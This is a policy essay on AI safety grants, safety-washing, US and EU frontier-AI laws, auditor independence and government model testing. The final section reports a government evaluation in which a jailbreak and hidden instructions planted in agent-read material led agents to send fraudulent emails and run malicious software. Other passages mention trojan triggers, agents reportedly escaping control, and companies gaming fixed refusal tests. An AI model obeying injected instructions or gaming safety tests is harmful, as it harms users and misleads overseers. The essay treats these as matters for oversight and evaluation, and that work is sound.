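An agency's best chance to prevent relabelling is the funding notice, which tells applicants what reviewers will look for. Agencies can rarely add rules once a grant has begun. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs) that US federal agencies posted between 2009 and 2024. They searched for terms such as "machine learning", read the 633 notices that matched, and kept 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it.

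Only nine of the 407 notices, about 2 per cent, set criteria or conditions specific to AI. Twenty-five concerned sensitive areas such as policing, education or health care. In 109 notices, the agency suggested AI as a tool for another purpose, such as finding tenants at risk of eviction. Applicants for those grants had a reason to mention AI but seldom had to explain how they would keep it safe.

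The figure covers only part of American research funding. The data lack NSF and NIH, the two agencies most likely to fund academic work on AI, probably because they publish notices on their own sites. Bateyko and Levy also left out defence and intelligence agencies. Many of the notices they did include concerned training or public services, where a question about AI safety research would make no sense.

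Bateyko and Levy studied how agencies govern the use of AI and did not look for relabelling. A direct study would compare applicants' methods before and after a safety programme opened, and do the same for similar researchers who never applied. Applicants would be relabelling if their methods stayed the same while more of their abstracts mentioned "safety".

### Would a compulsory statement help?

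An agency could require all applicants for AI funding to explain how their project would make AI more trustworthy. These explanations would help reviewers only if real safety researchers wrote noticeably better ones than relabellers did. Otherwise, the chance that any given project is real safety work would still be 20 per cent.

Two of the nine notices show how much a notice's wording matters. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services asked applicants to show that they were familiar with principles of safe and responsible AI, which anyone can do by quoting the principles. In 2018 the National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, required the winners of a grant for tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes so that a third party could audit them, and good writing would not help a faulty prototype pass.

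A general compulsory question would probably produce boilerplate. If applicants already echo the words in NIH's notices, they would surely echo the question too, and a language model can now draft the answer in seconds. Applicants would find it harder to bluff if the agency asked which failure the project addresses and what result would show that the method had not worked. The agency would still need someone who could judge the answers. The State Department once restricted AI projects in a programme on Eastern Europe partly because it had no expert who could evaluate them.

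The requirement could also hurt good research. A mathematician whose theorem might prove useful to safety in ten years would struggle to write a convincing statement, and could lose funding to someone who writes well about relabelled work. Applicants to general AI programmes should at least be free to answer "none" without losing points, because a penalty would give them a reason to relabel their work.

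### NSF's "Super Intelligence" research

Funders relabel research too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Outside government, the new term usually means an intellect beyond human abilities, but the order applies it to every technology that federal law already classes as artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing grants are exempt and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

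Nothing on NSF's web pages suggests that the new name changed what the agency funds. The older page, NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a figure of over $700 million a year under five headings and listed 12 funding programmes. The renamed page, NSF's *Super Intelligence*, has the same figure, headings and programmes. It also lists three more programmes, one on preparing the country for AI and two on engineering, but these may be unrelated to the order. NSF now says it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s, and its link for finding "SI" funding still searches for "artificial intelligence".

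A list of programmes doesn't show which grants were awarded, and awards made under the new name will take time to appear. If they differ from earlier ones, the name may not be the cause. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced nearly three weeks before the order that the agency was already consolidating its funding programmes.

An earlier change matters more for safety. An older NSF list, preserved on a university web page, VCU's *Artificial Intelligence*, included "trustworthy and ethical AI" as one of six uses of the $700 million. NSF had dropped that entry before the renaming, and none of the 15 programmes now listed has safety in its name. NSF may still fund such work through other programmes, such as the one on formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves). But applicants notice which words an agency has stopped using. A researcher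 who studies the oversight of AI agents might now call the project "reliability", and anyone who counted safety grants by keyword would then miss it and underestimate the government's safety spending.

The new name also makes grants harder to count. Giella found that half of 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about super intelligence still had "AI" in their descriptions. A legislator comparing grants from 2025 and 2027 will have to search for both terms, or a change in wording could look like a change in spending. A legislator who hears that NSF spends $700 million on super intelligence might also think the agency is studying machines that outthink people, when much of the money goes to the same classifiers, robots and school programmes as before.

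### When a new label does some good

A fashionable label can attract able people. Myers found that the extra cost of funding research on chosen topics may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue those grants. The 2018 version of the paper was more cautious, finding that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same. If the result carries over to AI, a safety programme might attract an expert on formal methods who had never considered the subject. That expert might start with an old project under a new title, then move on to new work on safety.

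Nanotechnology also turned out to be more than a slogan. Another article in The Conversation acknowledges that the word can be a catch-all, but describes a growing field in which many scientists are slowly learning to use chemistry to build useful things from the bottom up.

Relabelled work can be worth paying for, depending on what would have happened without the grant. A team might have a method for finding hidden behaviour in language models that it has always called software testing. If the team is about to run out of money, a safety grant lets useful research continue, and the new label is more accurate. If another agency already pays for the whole project, the safety grant buys nothing extra, however good the reported results are. If the team's work only raises its models' scores on general tests, the grant does little for safety, whether or not the team has other funding.

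A reviewer who rejected all old work would turn the team away even in the first situation, where the grant would do the most good. A better test is to ask what the team would do without the money, although every applicant has a reason to say the research would stop.

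## Do AI safety laws reward paperwork or results?

Safety laws can create the same temptation as safety grants. A company legally required to publish a safety document can write one without changing how it builds its models.

Most of the laws on advanced AI passed by December 2026 require companies to publish a plan and follow it. These laws can catch a company that lies or breaks a clear promise, but they do little about one whose plan is too weak. Several bills in Congress would add outside assessors, but their effect would depend on who chooses the assessors and what happens when they find a fault.

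### Four kinds of duty

A duty to publish a document is the easiest kind to satisfy, because a company can describe its practices in general terms. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" framework that covers its safety practices only briefly. Anyone can show that a document is thin by comparing it with competitors' documents, but the company suffers only embarrassment unless the regulator can reject the document.

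When a law requires a company to follow its published document, the promises in it become enforceable, so it is safest for the company's lawyers to promise very little. Under such a law, Naver would risk a fine if it missed one of the evaluations it firmly promised to run every three months, while Google DeepMind's looser wording would carry little risk, even though Naver's promise was better. Auditors with access to internal records, or employees who can safely speak up, can reveal a broken promise, but they can't do much if the promise is too vague to break.

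If the government sets the standard, the company no longer controls the wording, but it can still prepare for the test. For example, a regulator might require models to refuse 99 per cent of a fixed list of requests for help with weapons. A company could train its model on similar requests until it passed, but the model might still answer requests that were worded differently. The regulator could catch this by keeping the list secret and changing it often. A badly chosen standard would be harder to fix, because every company would be spending money to meet it.

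Liability, the duty to pay for harm, depends only on results. A company can ignore it until something goes wrong, and may avoid paying if nobody can trace the harm to its model. Lawsuits can expose carelessness by forcing companies to hand over documents. But no company can pay more than it owns, which weakens liability most for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $50 million would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected damage by $250 million but the company's expected payments by only $10 million, so a company that cared only about its own costs would not buy it.

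### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

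SB 53 also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

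This comes close to a legal ban on safety-washing, though a narrow one. If a company's tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would break the law by announcing that the tests had found no such danger. But it could safely say that it "takes these risks very seriously", since nobody could prove that false. The ban doesn't cover false claims that a chatbot is unbiased or suitable for children, though ordinary consumer law may.

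The ban also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, companies might stop publishing test results for fear of being fined for an honest mistake, and legislators would lose accurate information as well as false claims. The drawback is that the attorney general, the only official who can sue under these provisions, may have to establish what the company knew.

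The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the biggest. The damage to a company's reputation would probably cost it more.

In February 2026 Fortune reported an early dispute over SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for hacking, but it said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI may well be honest about what it meant, but companies have little reason to write clear frameworks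 if they can defend themselves by pointing to ambiguous wording.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes publishing safety frameworks as an emerging consensus among regulators.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so it combines the same two duties as SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

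New York also gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write rules, and the department could use that power to require more detailed frameworks. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal agency could.

The Illinois law adds independent audits. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the company they audit hires and pays them. Bullock thinks auditors will compete to be the least trouble to their clients, and blames this more on the state's limited capacity to run an audit programme than on the drafting of the law.

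### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring results. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of new models with systemic risk have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company could therefore break the law by leaving a serious risk in place, even if it had published an excellent plan.

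In July 2025, independent experts finished drafting a code of practice for the European Commission. It explains how companies can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it defines measurable risk levels and justifies them. A company could exploit this by choosing a level that its models are unlikely to reach. The code also calls for outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. However, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company for supplying misleading information.

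Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The maximum matters only if companies expect the Commission to find violations. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) notes growing doubts about whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act.

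European liability rules are less complete. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed with Jahangir the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning blame when several companies contribute to a system. A separate law on defective products will fill part of the gap. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless.

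### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 111 would require much the same frameworks and reports as California does, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for these documents, so the department could reject a framework as thin as xAI's.

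Section 112 would require large developers to hire a licensed private auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organisation, within a year and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate. The second check matters because a company could follow a weak framework and still have inadequate safeguards.

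The draft defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A company could meet this standard with weak safeguards by predicting large benefits. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion, and the company predicts benefits of $10 billion. If weaker safeguards raised the chance to 4 per cent, the expected loss would be $8 billion and the model would still pass. An auditor would need to examine the forecast of benefits as closely as the safety tests, and ask whether the people who bore the risk would receive the benefits.

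Bullock also pointed out that the draft doesn't clearly require developers to act on an auditor's findings. The government could fine a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but the company could pay for a critical report every six months and carry on as before.

Employees are among the people best placed to expose such a company, but the draft would have protected them only if they reported violations of federal law, not if they reported a serious danger that broke no law. Where the law mainly requires a company to follow its own plan, many dangerous practices could be legal. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far, but that it would do more harm than good because it would block many state laws for three years. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix the problems with auditing and whistleblowers.

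Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the core of the draft as a bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, notes how fast this was for Congress. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had complied. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

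An auditor who found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. This gives the audit real consequences, but only in an emergency. The summary describes no order for a company with inadequate safeguards whose model poses no imminent danger. Publishing the yearly compliance audit, with sensitive parts removed, would put some pressure on such a company.

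The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress has a similar threshold for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would rely on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Anthropic replied that the draft contained policies it had been openly recommending since June, which addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of weakness. It is fair to criticize the requirement that a risk be imminent, but the July FRONTIER Act had it too.

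Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor, no longer overrides stronger state laws but still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would require models to meet government safety standards, place government evaluators inside companies, and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

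| Proposal | Who would assess the developer | What could follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed private auditors | No clear duty to fix the fault |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private auditors, for the very largest developers | Temporary restriction if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered private evaluators | Government may block the model if the risk is imminent |
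| MONITOR Act, December | Private verification organisations | No approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary may block release |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these. It is also the only one that would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. They note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately. It would be the hardest to satisfy with paperwork alone, because a company would have to pass someone else's tests and still pay if its model did harm. It would also do the most damage if the government chose poor standards.

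Senate negotiators were working on an AI bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators disagreed mainly over who should run the tests.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated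 some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants responded by polluting less.

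The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from who paid the auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work may have mattered as much, and that is harder to do for AI. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again, but a second auditor who doubted an AI company's safeguards could often offer only another opinion. Some parts of an AI audit can be repeated, such as running the company's tests or comparing its security records with its promises.

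Most of the American proposals keep features of the old Gujarat system. Under both the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own auditor. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a developer could still pay in full for a critical report and hire someone more lenient next time. The threat of losing a client would be serious because the market is so small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so an auditor that worked for all of them at equal fees would lose about a fifth of its income if one left.

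The bills have some protections. The June draft would have the government license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and withdraw licences. The July FRONTIER Act would add a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on how independent the auditors were. A bill in the New York State Senate would let the state bar an auditor's employees from working for a developer for a period after leaving. These rules would help, but none would stop a developer from choosing its auditor. Congress could borrow the Gujarat method by charging developers a fee, assigning licensed auditors at random and paying a small government team to repeat part of each audit.

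Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation says that licensing private auditors keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon become outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such auditors, makes a similar case in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office. This is a good argument for flexibility, but it doesn't by itself justify letting developers choose their own auditors. Congress could also keep the law flexible by letting an agency write and revise the standards, as the SAFE AI Act would.

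Government evaluators would not depend on developers for business, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks they could be faster and more independent while there are so few companies to assess. But they would depend on politicians, and Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department runs the government's testing centre, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. An official who thinks the risks are imaginary could dismiss a true warning, just as a paid auditor could approve an empty claim. Publishing both the auditors' findings and the government's response would make either failure easier to see.

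The choice is becoming urgent. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, so the market for these audits may take shape before Congress writes any rules for it.

### How much evidence should come before a rule?

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. He said that regulation had to rest on evidence and science, and then asked a group of researchers for advice. Several of them co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence. It recommends encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, monitoring harm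 after release and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that governments should seek evidence but warn that a high standard of proof can be used to delay action. Tobacco companies did this for decades by answering each finding about smoking with a call for more research. Evidence about AI also has predictable gaps, because companies decide what to reveal about their own models, harms that are easy to measure get more study, and harms that have never happened leave no record. A legislature that waits for proof will therefore tend to neglect unprecedented risks and those that companies can hide.

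The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since both argue for laws that make more information available. They differ more over what a lack of evidence means. For Casper and colleagues, it may mean only that nobody outside the company has been able to look for evidence.

SB 53 applies the argument for requiring disclosure before specific precautions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. By making companies publish their practices and report incidents, California can learn which precautions work before it requires them. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the final step, and that the state still needs better ways to test models and fuller reports of serious incidents. One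 co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic, a company the law covers.

Bullock adds that regulators learn by regulating. An agency can't hire experts and master a technical field within months of a disaster, so even a modest law has value if it gets an agency started.

Regulators learn less from disclosure when every company chooses its own tests, because nobody can compare the results. Legislators who want a law to produce evidence should require at least a few common tests and ask companies to report failed safeguards as well as successful ones.

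Twenty organisations told Senate leaders in a letter on 16 September 2026 that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked that the government, not the companies, set those standards, that independent audits be compulsory, and that states keep the right to pass stricter laws. As evidence, they cited that summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped human control, and accused companies of not being fully open about them.

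The letter makes a stronger case for audits than for standards. If companies hid incidents, that is a good reason to stop relying on voluntary disclosure, but mandatory disclosure with inspections might also fix the problem. The signatories do not say what the standards should require. Still, they are right that disclosure alone leaves a gap, because a company can openly describe an inadequate precaution without breaking the law.

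Even if legislators wait for evidence before passing a law, the government may still intervene. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock takes no side on whether the danger justified this, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no fair process. Without a law, officials may respond to the first serious scare with a rule based on less evidence than legislators would have had.

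The two sides could settle part of their dispute by considering each standard separately. Congress could already require internal audits, protection of model weights and tests before staff start using a model, none of which depends on measuring the chance of a catastrophe. For other standards, a disclosure law could give the regulator a deadline to either set a standard or publish its reasons for waiting. Companies could still ask for more research, but the regulator would have to say what the research was meant to find out.

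## How can a government check whether safety work is real?

Laws that produce more evidence about AI help only if someone in government can judge that evidence. A person without technical training can often find out, by asking a few questions, that a claim goes beyond what the test behind it showed. But checking a grant requires specialists, testing a model requires a laboratory, and finding out how a company handles its unreleased models requires people inside the company.

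### Three questions for a non-specialist

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, advises policymakers to ask exactly what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. A claim may concern something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or an abstract quality such as intelligence. A high score on a school mathematics test is good evidence that a model can do a calculator's job but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

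To decide whether the claim and the test match, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest five checks:

- Does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Do its results agree with a measure that people already have reason to trust?
- Does it measure the intended quality, or something else, such as skill at taking tests?
- Would the result hold in other settings?
- What happens when people act on the result, and does anyone lose by it?

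Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65 per cent right. If a model scores very well, its developer could claim that it answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. GPQA mostly supports that claim, since experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests. The developer would need more evidence to claim that the model answers specialised questions across the sciences, because GPQA doesn't cover medicine or engineering and all its questions are multiple-choice. GPQA gives little support to the boldest claim, that the model reasons like a graduate student. To support that, the developer would have to show good results on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles or philosophy, and compare them with established tests or real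 graduate exams.

The score is the same in all three cases. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and another reader might rate the second claim more favorably. But it is hard to see how anyone could support the third with GPQA alone.

The brief concentrates on capabilities, but its method also works for safety. In a hypothetical case, a company tells a committee that its chatbot is safe for teenagers because it refused 99 per cent of 500 requests for methods of self-harm. "Safe for teenagers" is an abstract quality, and the company tested only one part of it, leaving out eating disorders, sexual content and emotional dependence. Nobody compared the results with the judgement of doctors who treat teenagers. A chatbot that refused every request of any kind would have scored 100 per cent, so the test may measure caution more than safety. Teenagers also write in slang and talk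 for hours, while each test request was a single message in plain English. A blunt refusal might also leave a distressed teenager without help. The evidence supports a much smaller but still useful claim, that the chatbot refused 495 of 500 direct requests.

A legislator could do all of this without knowing how a language model works. But the questions can't reveal evidence that the company left out. If the company ran twenty tests and reported the best three, each of the three might match its claim. Asking which other tests the company ran helps, but the committee has to trust the answer.

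The questions also work only if the claim is precise enough to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most of what AI companies say about losing control of their systems is too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works for the testing group METR, thinks outside investigators should spend less time checking companies' statements and more time producing new evidence.

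A claim can also fail the third question and still be true. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in the fields that mattered. A legislator who read only that the report's evidence was inadequate might have dismissed a claim that was probably right.

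### Checking what a grant buys

Research grants are harder to check with these questions, because an applicant hasn't tested anything yet. Funding agencies have several other methods, but none of the evidence for them comes from AI safety grants, so it is a guide at best.

Most agencies already use expert reviewers, and asking them to declare their interests costs almost nothing. A declaration shows whether a reviewer owns shares in an AI company or has written papers with the applicant, but not whether the reviewer has spent ten years defending a rival theory of safety. Banning everyone with a connection would not work either, because the field is so small that few of the remaining reviewers would understand the applications.

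Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that projects with better review scores went on to produce more papers and citations. But when Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers score 25 NIH applications, scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different ones. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the most likely explanation is that reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can't reliably rank the strong ones. Neither study tested whether reviewers could recognise a relabelled project.

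An agency that asks applicants what result would count as failure should ask for a number. A team working on scalable oversight might write that its method has failed if a weaker model using it catches fewer than 80 per cent of the errors the team has planted in a stronger model's work. The team would also have to set a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a supervisor that flagged everything would pass. Psychology offers some evidence that such commitments change what researchers report. Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary papers with studies that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the others. However, applicants choose their own threshold, so a team can pick one it has already met in private.

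Paying in stages limits the loss when a project turns out to be empty. An agency might give a team $150,000 to show that a method works on a small model, and another $850,000 only if it does. This catches teams that can write a proposal but can't do the work. It is less likely to catch teams that relabel unrelated work as safety research, because they can still meet every milestone. In a study of the US Department of Energy's grants to small companies, Sabrina Howell found that a first award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital, while the much larger second award made no clear difference. This supports making more small first grants, though Howell did not test whether the second stage screened out bad projects.

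With a prize, the funder pays nothing until someone succeeds. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best entry travelled just over seven miles, and DARPA kept its money. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. Nobody had to judge whether the teams' proposals were sincere. But a prize needs a clear test of success, and for much of AI safety nobody knows what that test should be. Prizes also favour teams that can pay their own costs up front.

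Some safety problems have a clear test of success. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect hidden "trojans", which make a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the teams' detectors on models that the teams had never seen, so a team could not pass by writing well or by tuning its detector to the answers. An agency would still need specialists to judge whether a detector that finds planted trojans would also find a fault that nobody planted.

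Replication, in which a second team repeats the work, catches mistakes, luck and fraud. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. Repeating an AI experiment can be easier, because code doesn't vary as people do, but a university cannot repeat work on a model it isn't allowed to use. Replication also does little to detect relabelling, because an image classifier may reach the same accuracy in the second laboratory and still do nothing for the safety of advanced AI.

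An agency could look for relabelling directly by auditing a random sample of finished grants. Specialists would compare what each team promised with its work before and after it received the grant. Suppose an agency audits 50 of its 500 safety grants and finds that 15, or 30 per cent, paid for old work under a new name. The true share across all 500 probably lies between about 17 and 43 per cent. The agency couldn't use such a rough estimate to rank two programmes, but it would know it had a problem.

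Audits may also deter misuse of funds. In a randomised experiment on road-building in Indonesian villages, Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Those auditors looked for missing money and materials. Whether research served its stated purpose is more open to argument, and a researcher who lost future funding over such a judgement would need a way to appeal.

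These methods mainly catch empty work that an agency has funded or is about to fund. To learn how much useful work it turns away, the agency could also fund and audit a few rejected applications chosen at random. If it picked 20 out of 900 rejected projects and 5 proved useful, the best guess would be that about 225 of the 900 were useful. With so small a sample, the real number could be under 60 or close to 400, but most agencies have no estimate of this error at all.

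### Research that fails the tests for good reasons

A strict funder could unknowingly turn away much more useful work, because many of the checks above favour clear results on existing systems. Theorists often have no benchmark to report and may not be able to name an experiment that would count as failure. The same is true of engineers who think the whole field has misdescribed the problem.

Reviewers seem to mark down unusual ideas even without such rules. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers at a medical school each evaluate 15 short proposals, and the more novel proposals got lower scores. Some novel ideas deserve low scores, and the experiment did not test which proposals would have worked.

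A study of how biologists are funded gives governments a reason not to apply the same milestones to every project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, gives selected scientists several years of support and tolerates early failure. NIH grants at the time had shorter cycles and more closely defined goals. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found that the institute's scientists produced far more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists on NIH money, but also more flops. The institute chose its scientists for their promise, so even careful matching can't rule out that it chose better ones.

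An agency could set aside perhaps a tenth of its safety budget for work that can't meet the usual tests, and ask those applicants what they expect to learn instead of what score they expect to raise. People who relabel other work as safety research would notice this opportunity too. The agency could limit what they gain by keeping the grants small and having new reviewers assess each one before renewal.

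### Government testers

Grant reviewers depend on what researchers tell them, but a government with its own laboratory can run its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American testing centre until recently called CAISI both do this.

Neither has a general legal right to examine a company's unreleased models, so they rely on agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American centre that allowed tests before and after release. In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both governments' institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Early versions give testers more time and let them see whether a fault appeared or disappeared late in training. OpenAI added that it reported the assessors' findings in its own documents "where possible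 and relevant", so the company kept much of the choice about what the public learned.

A government doesn't need a developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own computers. In one experiment, testers sent plainly malicious requests using a well-known jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In another, testers hid hostile instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow the hidden instructions, and some sent fraudulent emails or ran malicious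 software inside the simulation.

A difference of 94 to 8 is too large to put down to chance. But the American models may still be easy to break, because their developers may have trained them against that particular jailbreak, and a newer one could have worked better. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre that published it is part of his department, so it is fair to ask whether it would have published the opposite result. However, other laboratories could download the same DeepSeek models and try the same attack, which protects against bias better than any assurance from the centre.

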